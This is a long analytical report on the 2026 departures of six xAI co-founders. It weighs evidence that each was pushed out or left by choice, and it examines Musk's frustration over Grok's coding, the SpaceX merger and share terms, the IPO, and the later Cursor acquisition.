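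The diagnosis and the theory about overwork both come from Yang himself, but there is little reason to doubt that he left because of his health. He was the only founder to give a specific reason. He also left 13 days before SpaceX announced the merger and three weeks before Musk presented the reorganization, so he wasn't reacting to either announcement. The reports of founders losing their duties concern Wu, Ba and Zhang, not Yang.

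Yang's advisory role is weaker evidence that he left by choice than it looks, because companies sometimes offer such roles as a courtesy to people they want gone. But it is consistent with the other evidence. His remark about pushing himself hard is relevant to what working at xAI was like, but it doesn't show that he was forced out.

Musk's explanation cannot apply to Yang, who left in January, because Musk wrote that he had reorganized xAI "a few days ago". But the February reports that half the founding team had gone counted Yang among the six, and several gave Musk's explanation alongside the total. A reader could easily conclude that Musk had claimed to have parted with all six.

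### Guodong Zhang

Zhang's departure fits the second kind of push. He told colleagues that he was leaving after Musk had blamed him for problems with the coding product and taken away his main duties, according to two people familiar with the decision who spoke to the Financial Times. Babu relayed their account for Reuters on 13 March in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*.

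Zhang's behavior suggests that he resigned and that Musk didn't dismiss him on the spot. Telecomlive's *Exodus of cofounders from Elon Musk’s AI startup continues*, summarizing a Business Insider article from before he left, reports that he told colleagues he planned to leave "in the coming days". *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (Curry, 2026) also calls his departure a resignation. The statements about Zhang can therefore all be true. Musk took away his main work, Zhang decided not to stay for what was left, and he wrote a cheerful post on his last day. Musk's post that day about rebuilding xAI doesn't mention him.

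Kroiss had run the coding unit since February, so Musk may have been holding Zhang responsible for his earlier leadership of Grok Code. It is unclear which duties Musk took away, but Zhang had been running Imagine and had probably overseen pretraining. The Information's org chart had placed him among the company's most important figures in November, and losing either role would have been a serious demotion.

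Zhang was reportedly blamed and lost his duties before his departure was announced, which is not the usual order in a handover. A handover is still the most plausible innocent explanation, because companies normally reassign a senior person's work before his last day, and someone who sees the duties move may not know that he has already resigned. But the two sources also knew about the decision itself, which makes such a misunderstanding less likely.

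Zhang was very probably pushed out, although the two sources are anonymous, spoke to the same newspaper, and may have heard the story from the same person. Two people with knowledge of a specific decision are still much better evidence than anything available for the other four disputed exits. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba

Wu and Ba left within about a day of each other. *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, 2026) reported that neither of them gave a reason in his post or described his plans in any detail. Wu's line about small teams hints at a new company, but he didn't announce one. Ba came closest to explaining his departure when he said it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". This is a pun on the gradients that steer a model's training, and it means roughly that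 he wanted to rethink his direction. He also predicted that AI systems would probably start improving themselves in a continuous loop within 12 months. That may be why he wanted to rethink things, but he didn't say so.

The main evidence that the two men were pushed out is Business Insider's report that some of their duties had moved under Zhang and that Wu's role had narrowed. Wayt reported that demotions were common at xAI during 2025, so a demotion shortly before either man left would not have been unusual.

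The same reporter wrote in The Information that when Musk concentrates on a problem, people tend to leave, either because he fires them or because he "makes their lives so miserable they quit". The reporter thought this seemed to have happened again that week with Wu and Ba, but didn't say whether Musk had fired them or made them miserable. Making someone miserable counts as pushing them out only if it included taking away their main work. The reporter also expected more senior people to leave, given Musk's dissatisfaction with progress on Grok, and three more founders left within about a month.

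The Financial Times linked Ba's resignation to tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas. Ba did not immediately reply when Reuters asked him about it. The report makes it less likely that he left only to think about the big picture, but it is consistent with several explanations. Ba may have found the demands unreasonable and quit, or Musk may have decided that Ba wasn't meeting them and given his work to someone else. The tension may even have been mainly between Ba and his own staff.

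Whether Wu and Ba were pushed out depends largely on whether Musk settled the new structure before they resigned. If he did, they would have learned that neither reasoning nor research had its own unit, and that neither of them would head any of the four units. For people so senior, that is very close to losing their main duties. If they resigned first, Musk may have left out those units simply because he had nobody to lead them. The dates given for the reorganization conflict, so either order is possible.

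The timing of Ba's post is weak evidence of whether he left or was pushed out. He posted on Tuesday evening, probably the same evening as the staff meeting. He may have just lost his place in the company, or he and Musk may have agreed on his exit earlier and wanted it to be public by the time Musk presented the new structure.

Wu's standing with Musk had fallen especially fast, from a promotion in 2025 to a narrower job by early February. This may explain why he resigned and why he wrote about it the way he did.

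Wu and Musk could both have been telling the truth if Musk cut Wu's role knowing that Wu would probably leave. In that case, Wu resigned and Musk also parted ways with him. Their accounts conflict only if Musk wanted Wu to stay and later claimed Wu's decision as his own. The same goes for Ba.

The reports don't establish whether either man lost his main duties or still ran most of his old area on his last day. Business Insider's report, as summarized by Particle, says they lost "some" of their duties, and a handover before a planned exit could explain part of that. Each man is somewhat more likely to have been pushed out than to have left by choice. The case is a little stronger for Ba because the report of tension comes from a second newspaper with its own sources.

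### Toby Pohlen

Musk's February statement can't have been about Pohlen, because at the meeting where he talked about people who suited only the early stages, he put Pohlen in charge of Macrohard, the most ambitious of the four units. Pohlen left 16 days later.

Pohlen's post was even warmer than the others'. He thanked Musk "for taking me on board" and wrote that he had learned more about speed and product perfectionism than he could have imagined. He planned to sleep for more than eight hours a night, write down what he had learned and then think about what to do next, according to Business Today. Musk replied with a message of appreciation, Sen reported. The coverage includes no other public comment from Musk on Pohlen's exit, and this one doesn't resemble his remarks about parting ways. But Musk could have thanked Pohlen even if he had just pushed him out, and Pohlen could have thanked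 Musk for the same reasons.

It is hard to explain why Pohlen held such a large new job for only 16 days. He may have been exhausted before he took it, which would fit with his wish to sleep. He may have found Musk's goals for Macrohard impossible, or Musk may have quickly lost confidence in him. Pohlen had already led xAI's computer use team, so the technical side of the project probably didn't surprise him.

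Pohlen probably left before xAI stopped work on Macrohard, the project he led. His last day was 26 February, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported more than two weeks later, on 16 March, that xAI had put the project on "pause" in the previous few days. Quiroz-Gutierrez also presents the loss of staff as the cause of the pause. If Musk had stopped the project while Pohlen still led it, he would have taken away Pohlen's main job, and the exit would count as a push. Musk may have made that decision earlier, with the news taking two weeks to come out, but there is no direct evidence for that.

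Pohlen therefore probably chose to leave, although the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of an unusually recent sign of Musk's confidence in him and the lack of any report that he lost his duties. The lack of a report is some evidence, because the Financial Times and Business Insider both had sources inside xAI who were willing to talk about demotions. But it is weak evidence, because Zhang's loss of duties became public only because two people described it, and Pohlen may have lost his without anyone telling a reporter.

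### Zihang Dai

Babu's March article for Reuters leaves it unclear whether Dai was pushed out. The headline said Musk was "ousting" more founders, and the first paragraph described "more co-founders pushed out". The plural seems to include Dai, since the article names only him and Zhang as leaving that week. But Babu writes that Dai "reportedly left", and doesn't mention blame, lost duties or dismissal.

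Other outlets then changed the wording. The Daily Star's headline, *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders*, went further than Reuters, but the article says only that Dai "left". Curry, who also drew on the Financial Times, wrote that both men resigned after Musk raised the company's poor performance at a town hall meeting. The two writers chose different verbs for the same facts, and neither included a detail about Dai that would support the choice.

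Business Insider had separately reported Dai's exit, in an article that Telecomlive retold. The missing xAI badge on his X profile confirms that he no longer worked there, but not whether he chose to leave or was pushed out, or why.

None of these articles quotes Dai, and he was the only one of the six who did not post about leaving. His silence is weak evidence that he left on bad terms, because Zhang posted cheerfully even after losing his main duties. Dai may just have disliked making announcements.

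There are circumstantial reasons to suspect that Dai was pushed out. He worked on Grok Code, the product whose performance had frustrated Musk, and he left in the same fortnight as Zhang, during a round of dismissals in which auditors from SpaceX and Tesla let several employees go. But Babu also reported that researchers were still leaving because of burnout or better offers, so people on the coding team could have left in those weeks for their own reasons. There is no testimony that Musk forced Dai out, apart from the plural in Reuters' opening sentence and the articles that repeat it.

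### The six exits graded

The grades for Wu and Ba depend on how "pushed out" is defined. If it also covered people who quit because Musk had made the job unbearable, both would probably count, on Wayt's reading of events. Pohlen might too, given how soon he left. Under the narrower definition, knowing whether Musk had taken away most of their work before they decided to resign would settle the question for Wu and Ba. Even the basic circumstances of Dai's exit are unknown.

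| Co-founder | Own statement | Evidence about the person's job | Grade | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | Lyme disease; would stay on as an informal adviser | No reported loss of duties | Chosen | Strong |
| Tony Wu | "I resigned"; a next chapter | Business Insider: xAI had narrowed his role | Unknown, leaning toward pushed out | Weak to moderate |
| Jimmy Ba | "Last day"; wanted to rethink his direction | Business Insider: some duties moved under Zhang; Financial Times: tension over model performance | Unknown, leaning toward pushed out | Moderate |
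| Toby Pohlen | Thanks to Musk; planned to rest | Musk had given him Macrohard 16 days earlier | Chosen | Weak |
| Zihang Dai | None quoted | Babu: a general reference to founders "pushed out", but only "left" for Dai himself | Unknown | Very weak |
| Guodong Zhang | "Last day"; excited about his next chapter | Two people told the Financial Times that Musk had taken away his main duties | Pushed out | Fairly strong |

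## The case that Musk's frustration over coding drove the exits

The report that Musk blamed Zhang for xAI's coding product is consistent with Musk's public admission, in the week Zhang left, that Grok was behind in coding. Musk's frustration over coding explains Zhang's exit well and may explain Dai's, but it explains the other four much less well.

### Why coding mattered to xAI

The Next Web noted that writing software was perhaps the most valuable thing a language model could do for paying customers in early 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the market for coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025 and cited a projection of $22.2 billion for 2030, which works out to growth of about 24 percent a year.

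Cursor, a startup with an AI code editor, had already taken a large share of the market that xAI was just entering. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $2 billion, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026). That was well over half of what SpaceX's whole AI segment, including X, had brought in during 2025.

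Musk expected AI coding to matter far beyond subscriptions. At the February staff meeting, he predicted that people might stop bothering with code by the end of the year because AI would directly produce the binary (the machine instructions a computer runs), according to RTÉ's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Macrohard depended on coding too, since an agent that writes poor software can't do the work of a software company.

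### How far behind Grok was

According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary, the Financial Times judged in March that xAI's chatbot and coding system had failed to catch on with paying users and corporate customers, while Claude Code and Codex were spreading quickly through the software industry. xAI employees told the Financial Times that Grok also trailed both rivals on coding benchmarks (standard sets of programming tasks). The Next Web relayed that claim without any scores.

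Using benchmarks and press reports, the forecaster Peter Wildeford roughly estimated that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he ranked in a virtual tie for first place, according to Teslarati (2026). He put Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek nine months behind. This placed xAI much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic, even though xAI's executives claimed a training cluster equivalent to a million Nvidia chips. But Wildeford ranked developers overall, so Grok's gap in coding may have been larger or smaller.

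In January, Grok's website received 3.4 percent of the traffic to AI chatbots, compared with 64.5 percent for ChatGPT and 21.5 percent for Google's Gemini, according to Similarweb data that RTÉ cited. These figures aren't specific to coding either, because many of the visitors weren't writing software. They mostly show that xAI had a small audience to sell a coding tool to.

The most telling evidence comes from Musk's own employees. Some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools did it better, and some xAI staff were coding with Claude, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). These employees had good reason to use their boss's product, so if they still preferred a competitor's, the difference must have been obvious in daily work.

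### The admission and the audit

On 11 March, Musk arrived late at a conference and said he had been in a "giant sort of all-hands on coding". He told the audience that "Grok is currently behind in coding" and that he thought xAI would overtake its competitors, according to Tangermann in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. The company aimed to close the gap by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

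Zhang left the next day. That same Thursday, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two product and engineering leads from Cursor, who would report directly to Musk. Musk also posted that day that xAI was not built right, and Sherry (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits xAI ‘Wasn’t Built Right’*, writes that he was referring to the news of the two hires. If so, the remark that journalists quoted as a verdict on the whole company began as a comment on its coding problem. This is probably the best evidence that coding was on Musk's mind when he decided to rebuild.

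By then, the auditors from SpaceX and Tesla were examining individual employees' work and the quality of projects, and firing people whose work they judged inadequate. They looked particularly closely at xAI's training data and concluded that its quality was one cause of the delay in coding tools, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Tangermann reported that some staff shared this concern.

Poor training data is a plausible cause of xAI's weakness in coding. A coding model learns from existing programs and from records of people or other models fixing bugs and passing tests. If many of those examples are wrong or too easy, adding computing power doesn't help much. A company with many developers among its users can also learn from which suggestions they keep or reject. xAI entered the market late and had few such users, so its data could have been worse than Anthropic's even if everyone on the team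 had done good work.

Benjamin DeKraker, a former member of xAI's human data team, which produces training examples, wrote on X that he suspected managers had hidden "many of the foundational problems" from Musk until very recently. He also said that his supervisor had sent him a threatening email after he asked his followers for ideas to improve Grok. DeKraker left unhappy, and he was describing a suspicion. But if he was right, that would explain why Musk sounded so confident a month earlier, in February, when he said he expected Grok Code, xAI's coding models, to be "state of the art" within two to three months.

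### Who ran the coding product, and when

Musk had given the coding unit to Kroiss in February, so it seems odd that he blamed Zhang for it in March.

Most accounts of the February meeting say Kroiss was put in charge of the coding unit, and TechCentral.ie's *Void of tech talent at Elon Musk's xAI* describes his appointment as a promotion. The exception is Wallstreetcn's *xAI All-Hands Meeting* (2026), published two days after the meeting. It says Zhang led both coding and image generation, with Kroiss as co-leader of the coding team, and that Zhang also supervised the people who ran X.

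Later reports are consistent with a handover from Zhang to Kroiss. Sherry wrote in March that Zhang had "previously led efforts to improve Grok's coding abilities". In April, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported that Kroiss had led Grok Code. So Zhang probably ran coding until the reorganization and Kroiss afterward, possibly with some overlap. Wallstreetcn may have been describing the arrangement just before the change. It's unclear when Zhang took charge of coding.

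If that is right, blaming Zhang was not unreasonable. Models take months to train, so the product that disappointed Musk in early March depended mostly on decisions made the previous autumn and winter. By then Kroiss had been in charge for only a month. If Zhang also headed pretraining, as the Financial Times seems to have reported, the auditors' complaint about training data directly concerned his work, because choosing the data is a large part of pretraining.

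But Diego Pasini, not Zhang, was responsible for at least some of the data. Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, an org chart last updated on 27 February, lists Pasini as the head of the AI tutors, who teach Grok about their own subjects. Pasini also ran the human data team until June, when an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service took over, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Musk demoted Zhang three months before replacing Pasini, so Zhang would look like a scapegoat if the auditors mainly faulted this kind of data. But they may have meant other data, such as the code that xAI collected for pretraining.

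The org chart also helps show when Musk began to blame Zhang. According to the chart, Zhang and Pohlen had "taken on bigger roles", which suggests that Zhang was still in favor in late February, although the chart was slightly out of date because Pohlen had left the day before. Zhang then lost his main duties within about two weeks. Musk had known since at least February who was running what, so he probably learned something new in those two weeks, most likely from the audit. The timing is equally consistent with a less charitable explanation, that Musk was about to admit a failure in public and wanted someone to answer for it.

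### Which of the six exits coding can explain

Four of the six co-founders had already left when Musk admitted that Grok was behind in coding, which seriously weakens any claim that his frustration over coding drove the exits as a group.

Yang left because he was ill, with no apparent connection to coding. Wu's case is less clear. He led reasoning training, which is closely related to coding because a model can attempt a program many times and software can automatically test each attempt. A weak coding model could therefore have reflected badly on his team, but the reports that Musk had narrowed Wu's role don't give coding as the reason.

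The Financial Times and Wayt connected Ba's exit with broader complaints about the overall performance of xAI's models, which includes conversation and mathematics as well as coding. Wallstreetcn saw similar dissatisfaction behind the reorganization. A complaint about a coding tool can be much narrower, because a good model can be part of a badly designed product.

Complaints about coding and complaints about Grok overlap, because a coding tool can't be much better than the model that powers it. Counting every complaint about Grok as frustration over coding would extend the explanation to Ba and probably Wu, but would also make it too broad to explain much. Most people who run AI companies want better models, and founders don't usually leave in groups because of that.

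Musk's remarks in February don't support the coding theory either. He gave coding its own unit, and executives called it a priority, but he predicted success within months and didn't complain about failure. This is only weak evidence about his private views, since his public forecasts are usually optimistic.

TechCentral.ie calls Macrohard xAI's "coding project" and says it fell short of Musk's goals, which would link Pohlen's exit to Musk's frustration over coding. But the publication seems to have confused Macrohard with Grok Code, which was Kroiss's project. Pohlen had also been in charge of Macrohard for only 16 days, which was very little time to fall short of Musk's goals.

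After Zhang, Dai is the co-founder most likely to have left because of Musk's frustration over coding. He worked on Grok Code and left during the audit. If the auditors or Musk found fault with his work in particular, that would explain his exit. Nobody has reported that they did, and he could equally have resigned because the audit made xAI an unpleasant place to work. In that case Musk's frustration would still be part of the cause, but Dai would have made the decision himself.

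### What happened after the founders left

If the founders caused the lag, Grok should have caught up once other people replaced them. It did catch up, at least for a while, but so much else changed in those months that the recovery is weak evidence of who was to blame.

The first few weeks brought no visible improvement. In April Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, wrote to staff that the company was "clearly behind". He called the training performance of its computing systems "embarrassingly low", meaning that xAI was getting far less useful work out of its chips than it should have. Business Insider, which saw the memo, reported that he planned to fix this within two months. Kroiss had been responsible for training infrastructure since February, so at least one of the company's technical problems lay outside the units Musk had given Zhang.

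Nicolls also replaced much of the technical leadership. Milich and Ginsberg took over the product team, and Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, took over the later stages of training for Grok Code. A director of software from SpaceX's satellite business became head of data, which suggests that the auditors' complaint about data was more than an excuse to get rid of Zhang.

Musk then went beyond hiring. SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor in April that included an option to buy it, said in June that it would do so, and closed the $60 billion purchase around 15 August, according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). The price was about twice investors' valuation of Cursor the previous November, and almost a quarter of the $250 billion at which SpaceX had valued all of xAI in February. At that price, Musk must have wanted more than replacements for a few managers. He probably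 thought xAI lacked a product that developers already used and the data that came with it.

*SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first joint model on 9 July. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) said an internal memo had presented it as competitive in some respects with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By then OpenAI had clearance for a broader release of GPT-5.6. Musk had therefore missed the forecast he made in February, and he probably narrowly missed the mid-2026 one.

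By August the gap in model quality had almost closed. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5 Max, on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 21 August, Musk shared the following coding results from CursorBench, which appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

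| Model | Company | CursorBench score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 Extra High | SpaceX | 70.8% | $2.81 |
| Fable 5 Max | Anthropic | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Opus 5 Max | Anthropic | 70.0% | $8.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | OpenAI | 67.2% | $5.69 |

CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and SpaceX had owned Cursor for about a week when Musk posted the scores. A lead of 0.3 points would mean little even on a neutral benchmark. The cost difference is more impressive, since Grok did about as well as Fable for less than a sixth of the cost. Both August results are months old, and the leading companies have since released newer models.

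Musk was much gloomier in private that month. Around the day the purchase closed, he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing, according to Pearl's summary of what five insiders told The Information. He was apparently talking about Grok's place in the market rather than the model's quality, which was nearly level with the best, and he was also trying to motivate people who had just joined. Customers can stay with the tools they already know even after a model catches up, which can take only a few months.

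SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November but kept its agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act on a developer's files, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. xAI had originally chosen the name Grok Build for its own first coding tool. Developers had liked Cursor partly because it didn't seem to favour any one company's models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argues that the new name's success could depend on whether a rival keeps supplying its models. If that's right, Grok's models are still not enough on their own to keep Cursor's customers.

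Grok went from about seven months behind to roughly level in five months, without any of the eleven founders. Musk would have predicted this if he thought the founders were holding xAI back. But in the same period xAI gained Cursor's help with training, new managers and a plan to get more out of its chips, and any of these could have produced much of the improvement. Grok 4.5 also came out less than four months after Zhang left, so he and the other founders may have done some of the work on it.

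### What would settle it

The auditors' written findings would be the most useful evidence. If the auditors identified particular decisions Zhang made about Grok Code or its data, Musk had good reason to blame him. If they described a general shortage of good data and badly used chips, Zhang mostly took the blame for company-wide problems. A dated record of who ran Grok Code during 2025 would show how much of the product he was responsible for.

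To find out whether people or data caused the lag, SpaceX could train the same model twice, with and without Cursor's data, and compare the two versions on programming tasks that neither company designed. If the version without the data did nearly as well, new people and better methods would explain most of the recovery. It would also help to know when the pretraining of Grok 4.5 began and who led it.

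None of this would show why Dai left or whether coding had already turned Musk against Ba in February. Only people who were there could answer either question. Messages between Musk and Ba from January would be especially useful, because they would show whether the demands for better performance were about coding or Grok as a whole.

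## The case that the SpaceX merger drove the exits

Four of the eleven founders left xAI in its first 35 months, and five more left in the 38 days after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 2 February 2026. This timing makes the merger an obvious possible cause. The merger made the founders' shares easier to sell, moved the founders into a rocket company and gave Musk a stock market listing to prepare for, and any of these could have led someone to leave. But the reorganization and Musk's admission that Grok was behind in coding fell in the same 38 days, so the timing alone can't show what caused the exits. The merger documents explain fairly well why founders could afford to leave when they did, but contain much less about their reasons for wanting to leave.

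### The terms and the purpose

SpaceX and xAI signed the deal on Saturday, 31 January, and planned to close it that Monday, according to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The agreement priced a SpaceX share at $526.59, so an xAI share was worth $75.46. xAI had about 3.34 billion shares, counting stock options, staff awards and shares that investors had agreed to buy. Together they were worth about $252 billion, close to the $250 billion valuation in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX made up the other $1 trillion of the combined company's reported value.

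Musk presented the merger as a step toward orbital data centers, a network of satellites that would run AI models. Skeptics pointed out that it also met xAI's need for huge sums to buy chips and electricity, Nolan reported.

SpaceX's later disclosures mostly support the skeptics. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its investor prospectus filed on 1 June, before its listing, the company acknowledged that nobody had ever operated or tried to operate AI computing in orbit. It added that the satellites would make economic sense at scale only once its Starship rocket was fully reusable. Orbital data centers could therefore do almost nothing for xAI in 2026.

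The AI segment needed money immediately. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion and spent another $12.7 billion on data centers and other capital projects. SpaceX's satellite internet business, its only profitable segment, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion. In the first three months of 2026, AI capital spending reached $7.7 billion, more than nine times the segment's revenue for the quarter, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put at $818 million.

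Musk may well have believed in both purposes, but the need for cash better explains why he merged the companies that winter. He had done something similar before. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* recalled that in 2016 Tesla paid $2.6 billion for SolarCity, Musk's debt-laden solar company, based on a distant vision. But a richer owner could pay for more chips, which should have given researchers a reason to stay.

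### What a founder's shares became

Suppose, for illustration, that a founder owned a million xAI shares outright. SpaceX split its stock five for one in May. In June it sold shares to the public at $135 each, according to Tokenomist's *SpaceX Lockup & Vesting Tracker* (2026).

| Point in time | Holding | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the merger | 1,000,000 xAI shares | $75.46 | $75.5 million |
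| 2 February, merger | 143,300 SpaceX shares | $526.59 | $75.5 million |
| 4 May, five-for-one split | 716,500 SpaceX shares | $105.32 (merger price after the split) | $75.5 million |
| 12 June, listing | 716,500 SpaceX shares | $135.00 | $96.7 million |

Tesla's $2 billion of xAI preferred stock went through the same conversion and became 18.99 million SpaceX shares, according to the filing cited in *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026). This matches the conversion terms, since $2 billion buys about 26.5 million xAI shares at $75.46 each, and 26.5 million × 0.1433 × 5 is about 18.99 million. At the June offer price the stake was worth $2.56 billion, a paper gain of 28 percent, which may make it harder for the Tesla shareholders suing Musk to show that the investment cost them money.

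Outside investors received only stock in the merger, but SpaceX gave current and former employees, except Musk, the option of taking $75.46 in cash for each vested share (one the company could no longer take back). They had until 6 p.m. Pacific time on 27 February to decide. A founder who took the cash gave up the later gain, which would have been about $21 million on a million shares.

### Did the merger make it cheaper to leave?

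A founder of a private company can be rich on paper for years without being able to sell his shares. If he quits, he may not know when he can sell them or at what price. SpaceX's cash offer ended that uncertainty within four weeks, and Musk reportedly planned to list SpaceX as early as June. Founders who had stayed mainly to protect what they had already earned no longer needed to stay.

Wu and Ba left about a week after the merger closed, which fits this explanation well. Yang's exit doesn't fit, because he left 11 days before the companies signed the agreement. He might have known a deal was coming, but his diagnosis is enough to explain his departure.

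Pohlen did not need to stay until late February to take the cash offer, although his last day, 26 February, was one day before it expired. The offer was open to former employees, so he could have left weeks earlier and still sold every share that had vested by then. At most, staying might have let him sell a few more shares. Dai and Zhang, who left after the deadline, did not need to wait for it either.

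The main problem with this explanation is unvested stock. Startups usually give founders their shares gradually, most often over four years, and a founder who leaves early loses the rest. The merger didn't speed this up, because SpaceX converted unvested shares at the same ratio and kept their existing vesting terms.

If the founder in the example was three years into a four-year schedule, he still had about 333,000 xAI shares to earn. They were worth $25 million at the merger price, and he was earning about $2 million worth each month. By leaving in February, he would have given up all the unearned shares just before a listing that was likely to raise their price. For someone trying to make as much money as possible, the merger was a reason to stay.

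It's unclear how much stock each of the six had left to vest, but it was probably a lot. When the companies signed the deal, xAI had 123.9 million Class B common shares, which carried extra votes, and 44.6 million of them were unvested. Founders are the most likely holders of that kind of stock.

The prospectus also shows that SpaceX bought back 9.6 million Class B shares between 1 April and 11 May at an average price of $1.10, while paying $105.32, the split-adjusted merger price, for Class A shares. A company normally pays so little only when someone has left and it buys back their unvested shares at about the price they first paid, as the original contract allows. xAI's unvested Class B shares had become SpaceX Class B shares, so the sellers were probably people who had left xAI, and some were probably founders. SpaceX paid about $10.6 million for shares worth about $1 billion at the merger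 price.

That inference is based on the price and class of the shares, not on the sellers' names, and the sellers may include Kroiss and Nordeen, who left in late March. If it is right, leaving cost at least one person a lot of money.

The explanation could still hold if the founders cared more about having enough money than about making as much as possible. Someone who can suddenly turn $75 million of stock into cash may not put up with a bad job for another $25 million. In that case the merger helped a founder leave a job he already wanted to leave, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to.

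The rules on selling shares after the listing add little to this case. Under a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period, usually 180 days. Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX would release up to 20 percent of eligible insiders' shares much sooner, once it published its results for April to June. One expert told Fortune (2026) that she had never seen so large a share of a company's stock unlock before 180 days. But these terms became public in May, after all six had left. Lock-ups also normally cover former employees who hold stock, so leaving wouldn't have changed when a founder could sell.

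### Did researchers object to working for a rocket company?

The seven founders still at xAI when the merger closed had joined a small laboratory with a mission to understand the universe, and now worked for one division of a company that launches rockets and sells internet access. They had little say in the merger. xAI's board had a single director, almost certainly Musk, who also signed the agreement as xAI's president. The other founders could vote on the sale only as shareholders.

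Formally, SpaceX's managers took over xAI at once. Under the agreement, the officers of a SpaceX subsidiary became the officers of xAI's holding company. The subsidiary's president was Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer. SpaceX later wrote that integrating xAI had involved installing a new management team and structure, and controls suited to a larger organization. Someone who had enjoyed running his own research group could easily have disliked these changes.

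However, there is little sign of this in February. Johnsen's appointment was probably a legal formality, since the four unit heads Musk named that month reported directly to him. All four came from inside xAI, and three were founders. Wu and Ba had worked for Musk before the merger and would have kept working for him after it. If they objected to new managers, they did so before those managers arrived.

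The March exits differ from the earlier ones because managers from SpaceX and Tesla were by then auditing xAI's staff. Dai and Zhang both left during the audit. But Tesla's managers took part even though Tesla had not merged with xAI, so Musk could evidently move people between his companies without a merger. He might have ordered the same audit if xAI had stayed independent.

Pohlen's job may also have become entangled with Musk's other companies. By June SpaceX was describing Macrohard as a very early-stage collaboration with Tesla. If Tesla was already involved in February, Pohlen might have found that he controlled less of the project than his title implied. There is no evidence that this happened before he left.

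The merger agreement let SpaceX refuse to close the deal if something seriously damaged xAI's business, but it excluded damage from employees leaving because of the announcement. Such exclusions are standard, and the companies planned to close two days after signing, so the clause is very weak evidence that anyone expected the founders to leave.

### Did the listing put Musk under pressure?

Before selling shares to the public, a company has to show investors what they are buying, which for xAI meant publishing its losses and facing comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's February forecast that Grok Code would be state of the art within two to three months fits a listing planned for June. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX filed its first confidential papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on 1 April.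 Zhang had left 20 days earlier.

The pressure for quick growth could have extended beyond programming tools to consumer products. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reported in February that Musk was also frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbots with invented personalities, because people used them less than he had hoped.

This explanation is strongest when combined with the one about coding. Musk could have been unhappy with Grok's coding for months and lost patience in March because investors were about to examine it. That would account for Zhang's sudden demotion, and perhaps for the demands on model performance that the Financial Times linked to Ba's exit.

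Musk's behavior fits this explanation less well. Losing senior researchers and publicly admitting that xAI had to be rebuilt were poor ways to reassure investors. If he was worried mainly about the listing, he could have kept quiet until June, though he might have preferred to get the bad news out before the prospectus. He had been demoting people at xAI throughout 2025, long before the merger. In August, two months after the listing, he was still telling Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind. The listing may have added to the pressure, but it wasn't the main source.

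The dates of the filings and the exits are documented, but the link between them is inferred from timing, as are the other two explanations. Of the six founders, only Yang gave a definite reason for leaving, and it wasn't the merger.

### What SpaceX told investors about the departures

The prospectus comes closest to an official link between the merger and the loss of staff. In it, SpaceX listed the personnel changes it had made and its reorganization of the AI segment among its "integration initiatives". So the company treated at least some of the upheaval as part of absorbing xAI.

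The passage doesn't show that the merger drove out any particular founder. It covers a business with more than a thousand employees and the whole period up to June, including changes Nicolls made in April, after all eleven founders had left. SpaceX also had a reason to describe the upheaval as integration, because that sounds planned. It called the restructuring "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling AI platforms", which is very close to Musk's explanation in February.

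SpaceX was vaguer about the people who had left. It warned that the AI segment might experience "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition", presenting these mainly as future risks. Elsewhere it implicitly acknowledged earlier turnover by writing that "continued turnover" could hurt morale. It also disclosed that none of its key employees had a fixed-term contract.

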